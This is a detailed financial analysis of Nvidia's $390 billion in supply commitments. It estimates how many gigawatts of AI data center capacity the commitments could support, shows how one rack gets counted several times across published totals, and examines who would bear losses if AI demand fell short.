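AI labs usually contract with cloud companies for computing services, and the cloud companies then buy the hardware. The table lists examples of major agreements from September to November 2025. It does not give a current total, because the labs have since expanded some of their arrangements.

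| AI lab | Cloud company | Reported size | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion over roughly five years | Mostly Nvidia at the first sites |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Not specified |
| OpenAI | AWS | $38 billion over seven years | Nvidia |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion | Nvidia |
| Anthropic | Google | Tens of billions of dollars; up to 1 million chips | Google's TPUs |

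These contracts are stronger evidence of secured capacity than anything Nvidia has published about its own orders, because the labs have promised to pay for computing over several years. But the labs are buying a service, so the dollar amounts include electricity, buildings, staff and the cloud company's profit, and the last agreement involves no Nvidia chips. OpenAI also agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and 10 gigawatts of chips it is designing with Broadcom.

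Nvidia gave a more recent figure in August, when Kress said that OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing through 2030. Nvidia did not say how much of that was under contract and how much was only planned. Kress also said that Nvidia would provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts for another leading lab, which she did not name, in addition to substantial capacity the lab had secured without help.

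The planned part depends on money that the labs have not yet raised. Nvidia and six investment firms, including BlackRock, Blackstone and KKR, have announced financing platforms meant to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for the labs' infrastructure. The labs would not need that much new financing if they had funded contracts for everything they intend to build.

The labs' growth makes the plans more believable. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $81 billion at the end of October, according to 东方财富网. At that rate, it could pay for the $30 billion Microsoft contract with less than five months' revenue if it had no other costs. AI companies also raised more than $400 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026. Kress estimates that about 70% of such funding goes on computing, which would be about $280 billion. Startups can change how they spend that money,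 though, and some of it will go to clouds that use other companies' chips.

### How one rack appears in several totals

Suppose a cloud company orders one rack from Nvidia for $6 million and spends another $3 million on the rack's share of the building and power supply. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $1.5 million for the parts. An AI lab then agrees to rent the rack for five years at $3 million a year. The amounts are invented, but each row in the table shows a kind of figure that companies publish.

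| Who reports it | What it is | Amount, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Supply commitment for the parts | 1.5 |
| Nvidia | Expected sale, included in its visibility | 6 |
| Cloud company | Planned capital spending | 9 |
| Cloud company | Backlog, meaning contracted revenue it has yet to earn | 15 |
| AI lab | Commitment to buy computing | 15 |
| Sum | | 46.5 |

Adding up all five announcements gives $46.5 million for a rack that costs $6 million. All five figures can be correct because they describe the same machine at different stages, and the lab's commitment and the cloud company's backlog come from the same contract.

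The total grows further if the cloud company is a hyperscaler that rents the rack from an AI cloud instead of buying it. The AI cloud then reports the capital spending and a backlog of, say, $13 million, and the hyperscaler reports a matching commitment to the AI cloud. The backlog and the commitment add $26 million to the total without adding any hardware. Microsoft, for example, agreed in September 2025 to rent at least $17.4 billion of capacity from Nebius, which buys its GPUs from Nvidia.

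Nvidia uses the cloud industry's backlog as evidence of demand. Kress put it at $2.5 trillion in November, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. The backlog is useful evidence because customers have signed contracts for it, but it covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI, and the cloud companies will earn the revenue over many years.

The backlog also depends heavily on a few labs. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog, or roughly $280 billion. That figure includes OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft, so adding the two would count most of the money twice. Adding Microsoft's capital spending and Nvidia's forecast would count the money spent on hardware for the contract a third and fourth time.

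## How much computing capacity the purchases could support

Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments would pay for the components in about $1.4 trillion of its products. If those were all Vera Rubin systems, they would fill about 36 gigawatts (GW) of data centers. That is somewhat more than would be filled by all the AI hardware Nvidia will have sold from fiscal 2024 through fiscal 2027. Under other reasonable assumptions about Nvidia's margin and revenue per gigawatt, the estimate ranges from about 29 GW to 45 GW.

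### From components to gigawatts

At a gross margin of 73%, every $100 of sales costs Nvidia $27. Dividing the cost of the components by that share gives the sales they could support:

revenue supported = component cost ÷ (1 − gross margin) = $390 billion ÷ 0.27 = $1.44 trillion

On its August call, NVIDIA estimated that Vera Rubin could bring in about $40 billion in revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity. Dividing $1.44 trillion by $40 billion gives 36 GW. Spread over that capacity, the $390 billion works out to about $10.8 billion of components per gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems.

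The calculation depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the money that buys components for AI systems | 100% | Simplification |
| Share of each system's components that the contracts cover | 100% | Simplification |
| Cost of revenue that isn't components | None | Simplification |
| Gross margin | 73% | Top of Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 |
| Revenue per gigawatt | $40 billion | Nvidia's figure for Vera Rubin |

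### Revenue and GPUs per gigawatt

Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt has more than doubled in two generations, so the same spending on components now fills fewer data centers. The last two columns of the table apply a 73% margin to every generation, although Nvidia's actual margins have varied.

| Generation | Revenue per GW | Components per GW | Capacity from $390 billion of components |
|---|---|---|---|
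| Hopper | $18 billion | $4.9 billion | 80 GW |
| Grace Blackwell | $25 billion | $6.8 billion | 58 GW |
| Vera Rubin | $40 billion | $10.8 billion | 36 GW |

For comparison, Huang put ordinary, general-purpose computing at $3 billion to $5 billion per gigawatt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026).

Nvidia's estimate for the Ohio campus is consistent with the figure of $40 billion per gigawatt. The company estimates revenue of $150 billion to $200 billion per generation across 4.25 GW, which is $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, with a midpoint of $41 billion. However, both figures come from Nvidia and may share the same assumptions.

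The roughly 1.5 million GPUs in each generation there work out to about 350,000 per gigawatt. Each GPU therefore needs about 2.8 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other chips, networking and cooling, and a rack of 72 needs about 200 kilowatts. At that rate, 36 gigawatts could power nearly 13 million GPUs. Amazon's planned 2 million would need about 5.7 gigawatts if all were Rubin GPUs, and less if some were older models that draw less power.

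Nvidia calls the $40 billion a revenue "opportunity", and many customers will probably spend less. The figure includes networking and Groq-designed processors, which produce responses very quickly but at a higher cost. Huang expected the "vast majority" of data centers to use only the standard Vera Rubin racks. A customer that skips the Groq processors or uses its own networking pays Nvidia less per gigawatt, so the same Nvidia revenue would support more capacity.

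It is also unclear whether Nvidia's gigawatt figures cover all the power a site draws or only the power that reaches the computers. If they cover only the computers, and cooling and electrical losses add 20%, 36 GW of hardware would need about 43 GW of supply.

### Why 36 GW is neither a ceiling nor a floor

Nvidia could build more than 36 GW because the contracts probably don't cover every component in equal proportion. *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등* (박, 2026), citing the November call, reports that the commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. Other components are often quicker to obtain, and Nvidia can order them later.

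Suppose memory accounts for 70% of the $390 billion but only half of the component cost of each system. The $273 billion of memory would be enough for about 51 GW, but the other $117 billion of components would be enough for only 22 GW. Nvidia could reach 51 GW by ordering more of the other components. If it couldn't get them, it would be limited to 22 GW and have a large surplus of memory. The simple estimate of 36 GW lies between the two.

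Inventory adds a little more. At the same rates, July's $31.6 billion would support about 3 GW.

The purchases could also support less than 36 GW. Some of the money reserves or expands factory capacity, and Nvidia may have to pay separately for the components those factories make. Other purchases are for different products, including edge computing, which brought in 7% of October-quarter revenue, and processors and networking equipment sold on their own. If 10% of the $390 billion went to these uses, the estimate would fall to about 32 GW.

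Past commitments show that this conversion works poorly as a limit on sales. Fortune's (2026) report on Nvidia's February results gives the balances for October 2025 and January 2026. The table converts them at a 75% margin, close to what Nvidia earned in the following quarters, and compares the results with Nvidia's sales over the next year. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Date | Supply commitments | Sales they would support | Sales in the next four quarters |
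|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 | 201 | 362 |
| January 2026 | 95.2 | 381 | 424, including the forecast for January 2027 |

In the year after October 2025, Nvidia sold 80% more than its commitments alone would have supported, because it kept ordering components. The $390 billion in commitments would support almost twice the revenue Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028. If revenue stayed level after that year, the components would last until about November 2028. Demand may not hold up that long, so the $390 billion figure is more likely than the earlier ones to overstate what Nvidia eventually sells.

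### How much the estimate changes

Each row of the table changes only one assumption, except the last two, which change both the margin and revenue per gigawatt. The rows on memory prices assume that memory makes up half of component costs.

| Assumption changed | Components per GW | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.8 billion | 36 GW |
| Gross margin of 71% | $11.6 billion | 34 GW |
| Gross margin of 75% | $10.0 billion | 39 GW |
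| Revenue of $47 billion per GW | $12.7 billion | 31 GW |
| Revenue of $35 billion per GW | $9.5 billion | 41 GW |
| Memory costs 30% more | $12.4 billion | 31 GW |
| Memory costs 30% less | $9.2 billion | 42 GW |
| Contracts cover only 80% of component costs | $10.8 billion | 45 GW |
| Margin of 71% and $47 billion per GW | $13.6 billion | 29 GW |
| Margin of 75% and $35 billion per GW | $8.8 billion | 45 GW |

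A higher margin raises the estimate because each system then contains fewer dollars of components, but the effect is fairly small within the range Nvidia forecasts. Revenue per gigawatt matters more, and it will probably keep rising. SiliconANGLE reports that Huang expects it to go "higher", and the contracts run into the years when Nvidia plans to sell the generations after Vera Rubin. At $60 billion per gigawatt and the same margin, $390 billion of components would be enough for only 24 GW.

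Memory prices could also move by more than 30%. Contract prices for server memory rose 53% to 58% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm TrendForce, which forecast a further rise of 13% to 18% in the third (cited in 권, 2026, *엔비디아가 삼성·SK 하반기 성적표 쥔다…'AI 슈퍼사이클' 시험대*). Together, those increases total between 73% and 86% in six months. These prices are for standard server memory, not the HBM in Nvidia's GPUs, and the forecast of a 73% margin already allows for some of the increase. But if memory cost 80% more than the estimate assumes, the capacity would fall to about 26 GW. Prices may stay high, as TrendForce expects the shortage to last through 2028 (*NVIDIA's Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge*, 2026).

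Nvidia can protect its margin by passing higher memory costs on to customers, but the same $390 billion would still build fewer systems, each sold at a higher price. Estimated revenue can therefore stay the same while computing capacity shrinks.

Higher prices would reduce the number of chips Nvidia receives under its existing contracts only if those contracts fix how much it spends rather than how many chips it buys.

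### The estimate by year

A second calculation starts from Nvidia's expected sales. Revenue was $177.8 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and $115.8 billion in the October quarter. Adding the $130 billion that Nvidia forecasts for the January quarter gives about $424 billion for the year, and 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $741 billion.

At a margin of 72.5%, the middle of Nvidia's forecast, the products sold in fiscal 2028 would cost Nvidia about $204 billion. The $87 billion due that year under July's schedule covers 43% of that cost, and the contracts Nvidia signed in the October quarter could cover anywhere from none to all of the rest.

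Converting each quarter's sales into gigawatts gives a rough idea of how fast capacity is growing. The table assumes that everything except Vera Rubin brings in $25 billion per gigawatt, like Grace Blackwell. For the January quarter, it also assumes that data centers keep their 93% share of revenue and that Vera Rubin makes up 40% of data center sales, up from 19% in the October quarter. Dollar amounts are in billions.

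| Quarter ending | Data center revenue | Vera Rubin revenue | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 75 | 0 | 3.0 GW |
| July 2026 | 89 | 0 | 3.6 GW |
| October 2026 | 108 | 20 | 4.0 GW |
| January 2027, forecast | 121 | 48 | 4.1 GW |
| Fiscal 2027 | 393 | 68 | about 15 GW |

Data center revenue in fiscal 2028 would be about $689 billion. That corresponds to 17 GW if Nvidia sells only Vera Rubin systems, or 20 GW if a quarter of the revenue still comes from Blackwell. Revenue would grow by 75%, but the capacity shipped by only about 15% to 35%. Customers would spend most of the extra money on more expensive equipment for each gigawatt. If the figure of $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin doesn't include Nvidia's latest price increases, capacity would grow even less.

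Computing power should grow much faster than electrical capacity. Nvidia says Vera Rubin delivers 30 times as much throughput per megawatt as Grace Blackwell Ultra. Companies usually choose favorable tasks for such comparisons, so the gain on an average workload is probably much smaller. Even a threefold gain would give AI labs more additional computing power than a few extra gigawatts would.

If most of the new contracts end by January 2029, as those in July's schedule do, the $390 billion would let Nvidia ship 36 GW over about 27 months, or 16 GW a year. That is only slightly more than it is shipping in fiscal 2027, so growth in capacity beyond fiscal 2028 would need further orders.

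### How this compares with existing and planned capacity

The research organization Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips in use worldwide at the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW of data center capacity, and that Nvidia's chips provided roughly 60% of the computing power. If Nvidia's chips used a similar share of the electricity, they accounted for about 18 GW.

An estimate based on Nvidia's revenue gives nearly the same result. Its data center sales were $163 billion in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined, when Hopper was its main product, and about $194 billion in fiscal 2026, when Blackwell took over. At $18 billion per gigawatt for Hopper and $25 billion for Blackwell, that comes to about 17 GW. The similar results support Nvidia's figures for the older generations, although they aren't independent, because Epoch AI also uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate chip sales. Neither result can be used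 to check the figure of $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin.

Adding fiscal 2027 brings the total to about 32 GW. The components Nvidia has now committed to buy could therefore roughly double the world's stock of Nvidia AI hardware, measured by power, if owners kept their older systems running.

Companies' own plans give a sense of who might use it.

| Capacity | Size | What the figure covers |
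|---|---|---|
| AI clouds that work with Nvidia | 8 GW by the end of 2026, up from about 3 GW a year earlier | Installed capacity |
| OpenAI | About 12 GW | Existing and planned Nvidia computing through 2030 |
| Ohio campus | 4.25 GW | The first part of the site, for OpenAI |
| Amazon | Up to 5.7 GW | 2 million GPUs through July 2028, converted as above |

OpenAI's 12 GW is a third of the 36 GW. Adding up the rows would not show how much of Nvidia's future output has a buyer. The rows overlap because OpenAI rents from several cloud companies, some of OpenAI's capacity already exists, and the rows cover different periods.

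The expected increase of 5 GW at AI clouds seems consistent with the estimate of 15 GW for fiscal 2027. AI clouds, industrial and enterprise customers bought 44% of Nvidia's data center products in the first three quarters, which would be about 6.5 GW over the full year. The increase at AI clouds would be smaller because some of those products went to other customers and some were probably still on their way to a data center.

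Projections of electricity use suggest that 36 GW would be hard to accommodate. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. Average demand would rise from 47 GW to 108 GW. If 36 GW of new Nvidia systems ran at 80% of full power, they would use 29 GW on average, nearly half of the projected increase. Most of these systems would arrive before 2029. The projection may have been too low, because the agency made it before much of the recent growth in spending.

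### Why chips may wait for power and buildings

A finished system can't run without a building, cooling and electricity, which customers often have to arrange two or three years ahead. Nvidia can ship a rack within months of receiving its components, but a utility may need years to build a substation or connect a large new site. A developer can install gas turbines or batteries instead, but those also have waiting lists.

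At about $60 billion per gigawatt, 36 GW would cost customers about $2.2 trillion, including more than $700 billion for land, buildings, power and everything else Nvidia doesn't sell. The 17 GW estimated for fiscal 2028 would cost about $1 trillion. The five largest hyperscalers plan to spend $1.3 trillion in calendar 2027, but that also has to cover many other expenses, so AI clouds and outside investors would probably need to pay for a large part of the 17 GW.

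Shortages of powered buildings have already caused problems. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in inventory that it had nowhere to plug in. A year later, there is little sign of a widespread backlog of uninstalled chips, and Nvidia says its hardware is fully utilized at every cloud company it serves. But the first Vera Rubin systems went to sites that were ready for them, and installing later ones will depend on enough new sites opening in 2027 and 2028.

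Idle hardware loses value as it ages. If systems lose their value evenly over five years, a gigawatt of idle Vera Rubin equipment loses about $670 million a month. If Nvidia shipped 17 GW in a year but customers had room for only 14 GW, the other 3 GW would be $120 billion of equipment in storage, losing $2 billion in value a month. Customers would probably ask Nvidia to delay deliveries before that happened, which would leave Nvidia holding the components.

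Owners can avoid part of the wait by replacing older systems. A site that runs Hopper chips already has power, and swapping them for Vera Rubin would greatly increase its computing output without a larger grid connection. The building may need new liquid cooling and stronger floors, since the newer racks are heavy and draw far more power. If some of the 36 GW of new systems replace older ones, the total would grow by less than 36 GW. Rents for Hopper chips are rising, so few owners have a reason to retire them yet.

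Many of the planned sites will open too late to use most of the components in July's schedule. The first phase of the Ohio campus, for example, is not due until fiscal 2029, so the systems Nvidia builds before then will have to go elsewhere.

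## Who bears the loss if demand falls short

Nvidia's shareholders would bear most of the loss if demand for AI systems fell in 2027 or 2028, because Nvidia has promised to pay its suppliers, while many of its customers can probably delay or cancel their orders. A slump after January 2029 would hurt the suppliers more, because most of the payments in July's schedule end by then and the suppliers would be left with the capacity they added for Nvidia. Nvidia could keep paying its bills through a severe slump, but its profits would fall sharply.

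### How firmly the contracts bind Nvidia

Nvidia (2026) says in its quarterly report for July that suppliers buy materials according to criteria it sets, before it places firm orders. Until it places those orders, it can cancel, reschedule or adjust the supply agreements "in certain instances", possibly at a cost. Nvidia describes no such option for firm orders.

Nvidia could therefore probably still avoid spending part of the $390 billion. It does not disclose how large that part is, what canceling would cost, how late it can make changes, or whether suppliers would have to refund prepayments. It is also unclear whether the memory contracts, which account for most of the recent growth, are as flexible as the others. 卜, in *AI需求仍在狂飙！英伟达最新披露*, advises investors to watch for disclosures about prepayment and cancellation terms.

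The deliveries due soonest are probably the hardest to change, because suppliers must already have started making many of the parts. Agreements that pay for new production lines are probably hard to get out of too, since few suppliers would build a line for a single customer without some assurance of payment.

Nvidia has promised its suppliers much more over the long term than its customers have promised it. It had committed $187 billion to suppliers for the period after January 2027, but in July its customer contracts of more than a year had only $3.2 billion of revenue still to come. The $3.2 billion leaves out shorter contracts, so it understates what customers have ordered.

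Management expected to use almost everything it had ordered. Nvidia's liability for surplus purchases fell from $2.7 billion in January to $2.1 billion in July while its supply commitments almost tripled, so the liability dropped from 2.9% of commitments to 0.8%. It depends on Nvidia's own demand forecast and would rise quickly if that forecast fell.

### A fall in demand, step by step

Suppose Nvidia has ordered $200 billion of components for one year, to arrive in four quarterly batches of $50 billion each. It plans to use each batch in the quarter it arrives, in systems sold at a 72.5% gross margin. At the start of the second quarter, demand falls by 40% and stays at that level.

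The suppliers keep delivering, so Nvidia receives $50 billion of components in the second quarter but uses only $30 billion. The other $20 billion goes into inventory. Another $100 billion is due in the second half of the year, and Nvidia now expects to use $60 billion of it. Its surplus is therefore $60 billion, with $20 billion in inventory and $40 billion still to be delivered.

The table shows one way Nvidia might deal with the surplus. The terms are invented, and amounts are in billions of dollars.

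| What Nvidia does | Components | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels orders that are not yet firm, for a 20% fee | 15 | 3 |
| Delays deliveries until a later product can use the parts | 10 | 0 |
| Resells memory at 60% of its cost | 15 | 6 |
| Finds no use for the rest | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 29 |

Nvidia would record most or all of the $29 billion in the second quarter, when it first expected the loss. If only $5 billion of the useless components had arrived, Nvidia would still expense the other $15 billion immediately and record a matching liability for those firm orders.

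Second-quarter revenue would be about $109 billion, and the charge would reduce the gross margin from 72.5% to 46%. If Nvidia could not cancel, delay or resell anything, the charge would be $60 billion and the margin about 18%.

Nvidia would lose more from the missing sales than from the surplus components. It had planned to sell $182 billion of systems in the quarter, so lower demand alone would reduce gross profit by about $53 billion. That loss would recur each quarter until demand recovered, whereas Nvidia would take the charge for surplus components only once unless the outlook worsened.

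A recovery would also let Nvidia sell some of the parts it had written off. Those parts would no longer have any cost in its accounts, so the sales would show an unusually high margin.

In July, Nvidia's inventory showed no sign of a slump. Finished goods fell from $8.8 billion in January to $6.9 billion in July, even as sales grew. Raw materials tripled over the same period, from $3.8 billion to $11.3 billion, which fits Nvidia's explanation that it was preparing for Vera Rubin. If customers began to delay orders, finished goods would probably rise early on as systems went unsold.

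### Three earlier write-downs

Nvidia and Cisco have both written off surplus components before. The last column of the table shows how large each charge would be if it took the same share of Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue, which should be $424 billion.

| Case | Charge | Main cause | Share of that year's revenue | Same share of $424 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, fiscal 2023 | $2.2 billion | Weak demand for gaming chips and for data center chips in China | 8% | $34 billion |
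| Nvidia, fiscal 2026 | $4.5 billion | US export limits on the H20 chip | 2% | $9 billion |
| Cisco, fiscal 2001 | $2.25 billion | Collapse in telecom and internet spending | 10% | $43 billion |

Nvidia's current buying most resembles the buying that led to the fiscal 2023 charge. During the chip shortage of 2021, the company signed long-term supply agreements and paid some suppliers in advance. Then pandemic demand faded, cryptocurrency miners stopped buying, and Nvidia had parts it could not use. It sold most gaming chips through distributors and retailers, so it knew little about who wanted them. It now follows many data center projects years before they open.

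But Nvidia has also committed far more relative to its size. Its purchase obligations were about $9 billion at the start of fiscal 2023, a third of its annual revenue, compared with 92% now. The charge equaled about 24% of those obligations, and the same share of $390 billion would be $94 billion. That estimate is pessimistic, because many of today's deliveries are years away, which would give Nvidia more time to adjust.

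Investors are still suing Nvidia over an earlier cryptocurrency slump. They accuse it of misleading them in 2017 and 2018 about how mining affected demand for its chips and about its distributors' inventory. In March 2026, a federal court allowed the case to proceed as a class action. Nvidia has set no money aside for it.

The H20 charge resulted mainly from an export restriction, not from weak customer demand. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to export the chip to China, which left Nvidia with inventory and purchase obligations for a product it could hardly sell elsewhere. Nvidia first expected a charge of about $5.5 billion, but the actual charge was smaller because the company reused some materials. It reversed $180 million of the charge in the following quarter.

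A new rule could lead to a charge on a later product too. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia took another charge, of $0.4 billion, this time for the H200. The US had licensed small shipments to China, but the Chinese government restricted the sales. Both charges were modest because each restriction affected one product in one country while demand elsewhere was strong. A general fall in demand would affect most of what Nvidia has ordered.

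Cisco is the better comparison for a shortfall in demand. It had promised to buy scarce parts, and many of the telecom and internet companies that ordered its equipment depended on outside investors. When that funding dried up, Cisco's sales fell by about 30% in one quarter. Nvidia's AI cloud and AI lab customers have a similar dependence on investors, but more than half of its data center sales go to hyperscalers, most of which have large profits from other businesses. Cisco had enough cash to cover its losses, but its shareholders had to wait until December 2025 for the share price to return to its 2000 peak.

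### Whether Nvidia could pay

In July, Nvidia had $56.6 billion of cash and marketable debt securities and $33.4 billion of debt, including the $25 billion of notes it issued in June. Only $1 billion of the debt was due within a year, and the next repayment, of $4.75 billion, was not due until 2028. Nvidia could borrow up to $25 billion more by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, and had used none of that capacity. It also owned $42.8 billion of shares and similar securities in listed companies, but temporary restrictions prevented it from selling most of them.

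As of July, Nvidia's total future commitments required it to pay $120 billion by January 2027, $100 billion in fiscal 2028 and $98 billion in fiscal 2029. Its operations generated about $134 billion of cash over the four quarters to July (figures for the first two quarters are from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*). Most of the committed payments are for supplies, and operating cash flow is calculated after paying suppliers, so subtracting the supply commitments from it would count the same bills twice.

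A better test is how much revenue Nvidia would need to cover its payments in a bad year. The table estimates this for fiscal 2028, in billions of dollars, under the harsh assumption that the whole $111 billion increase in supply commitments since July is due that year.

| Payment in fiscal 2028 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supply commitments in July's schedule | 87 |
| Increase in supply commitments from July to October | 111 |
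| Other commitments in July's main table | 13 |
| AI cloud agreements | 6 |
| Operating expenses at the October quarter's rate | 37 |
| Dividends | 24 |
| Total | 278 |

Revenue of $278 billion would be about a third less than Nvidia expects for fiscal 2027. If revenue halved to $212 billion, Nvidia would be $66 billion short. Suspending the dividend would reduce the shortfall to $42 billion, less than the cash Nvidia held in July. The estimate leaves out taxes, share buybacks and the Ohio guarantee, which starts to take effect in fiscal 2029.

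Nvidia is also counting on customers to pay on time. In the July quarter, its operating cash flow fell to $24.1 billion from $50.3 billion in the previous quarter, even though sales rose by 18%. Nvidia attributed the fall to taxes and working capital, which includes unpaid customer bills and inventory. It gives some investment-grade customers up to a year to pay, and five direct customers accounted for 70% of the $63.1 billion it was owed. If one of them failed, Nvidia could lose money on systems it had already delivered, as well as on surplus components.

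Buybacks are the easiest spending for Nvidia to stop in a slump. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, about $22 billion of it through buybacks. In the first half of the year, it spent $45 billion on buybacks and dividends and $42 billion on shares in other companies, together more than the $74 billion its operations brought in. The new notes helped cover the difference. If Nvidia had already used much of its remaining $227.3 billion buyback authorization, it would enter a slump with a smaller financial cushion.

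Lenders seemed to consider Nvidia a safe borrower in June, when it sold the new notes at effective interest rates ranging from 4.39% for two years to 5.66% for 30 years. But the latest published figure for its supply commitments was then $119 billion, so we can infer little from those rates about how lenders see the $390 billion.

### The argument over excess supply

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, compared Nvidia with Cisco. He argued that cloud companies were building too much and overestimating how long their chips would remain useful. At the time, Nvidia's supply commitments were about an eighth of what they are now.

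Nvidia's plan to release a new product every year also makes it riskier to buy components years ahead, because parts for one generation may not fit the next. The company warns that customers may postpone buying a new generation if they lack buildings or money. Hudson Labs' *nvidia q2 2027 earnings*, a summary of the July report, lists surplus inventory and purchase obligations among the risks that management highlights.

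Nvidia says its supply commitments cover "current and future product architectures". That answer is fairly convincing for low-power memory, which several products can use and phone makers also buy, but less so for HBM, which is tied more closely to one generation of GPU. The mix of memory in the contracts therefore matters a great deal, but Nvidia has not disclosed it.

Supporters also point to the shortage. Morningstar argued in August that Nvidia's forecast could be too low if suppliers expanded faster. CIO Dive reports that Kress attributed tight memory supply to the same surge in demand that is driving Nvidia's growth. The shortage is a good reason to expect Nvidia to use its components, at least through 2027.

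Nvidia may have trouble reselling surplus memory despite the shortage. If AI demand is causing the shortage, a fall in that demand would help end it, and memory prices would drop just as Nvidia was trying to sell. The 60% resale price in the example above could easily be too high.

卜 writes that large advance purchases of memory can reflect confidence in the order book or a hedge against shortages. Nvidia's purchases probably reflect some of both. A company that hedges may deliberately buy more than it expects to need.

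The best reply to this concern is that Nvidia's high margins could absorb the losses. Futurum Group argues that Nvidia's pricing power can protect its profitability while memory costs rise. In the example, Nvidia still made a gross profit after writing off every surplus component. But its pricing power comes partly from the shortage. If demand fell short, customers with several offers of spare capacity would ask for discounts, and Nvidia's margins would fall along with its sales.

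Another worry is that Nvidia depends on few customers. Three direct customers accounted for 44% of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, though that figure probably overstates the dependence because direct customers include manufacturers that build systems for other companies. 卜 sees some protection in the breadth of Nvidia's investments, which cover 13 listed and 229 private companies, but that protection is weak in a general slump, when many of those companies would lose value together.

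Reactions to the November results were mixed. 东方财富网 listed new US export controls and pressure on margins among the uncertainties still facing the company. Kerravala was more positive and cited the long supply agreements as part of the evidence that Nvidia could carry on without its founder. The agreements are evidence that Nvidia planned ahead, but they don't show whether it planned for the right amount of demand, which is hardest to judge for the years beyond its published forecasts.

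### How losses would spread

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron would lose money in a slump even if Nvidia honored all its commitments. Nvidia could resell its surplus memory, which would put it in competition with them. It could also ask them to delay deliveries or lower their prices. They might well agree, because they would want Nvidia's orders for the next generation.

If Nvidia persuaded memory makers to deliver $20 billion of memory a year late, it would avoid a write-down, but they would go without that revenue for a year while still paying for their factories. Some could switch production from HBM to standard memory and get about three times as many terabytes from the same wafers. The added supply would lower standard memory prices, which would benefit PC and phone makers, who are now paying more because of the shortage.

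How much packaging and substrate companies lose depends largely on when demand falls. Kinsus and SPIL expect to finish adding capacity in 2028 and 2029 respectively, while nearly all the supply payments in July's schedule are due by January 2029. If their agreements follow a similar schedule, these companies could still have the new lines many years after Nvidia's commitments end. Nvidia's funding would cover part of the cost, and other chip designers might use some of the capacity, but many of them would also be selling less.

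AI clouds are in a weaker position because many borrow to buy Nvidia's systems, and some would struggle to repay their lenders if rents fell. Under the newer agreements in the July report, Nvidia typically commits to rent capacity for six years, and its commitment shrinks as other customers use that capacity. An AI cloud can also stop serving Nvidia if another customer offers a better price. Nvidia therefore pays most when demand is weakest. Its share of the loss was limited to $36 billion in July, and the AI clouds and their lenders would bear the rest.

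Some of the loss could still fall on Nvidia. If a partner failed, Nvidia might have to honor a guarantee or, as Hudson Labs notes, take on a long-term lease. Lenders that repossessed the hardware would probably sell it or rent it out cheaply, which would reduce demand for new systems.

The financing platforms Nvidia announced in August could add to its exposure. Nvidia may support the residual value of some projects, which generally means paying part of the shortfall if used hardware sells for less than investors expected. It describes this support as limited and optional, and the arrangements are still preliminary.

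Nvidia would also lose money on its shareholdings, which were worth $99 billion in July. A 30% fall in their value would cost it about $30 billion before tax, roughly as much as the write-down in the example. Nvidia could then no longer count on selling the shares to help pay its suppliers, though the loss itself would not require it to pay out cash.
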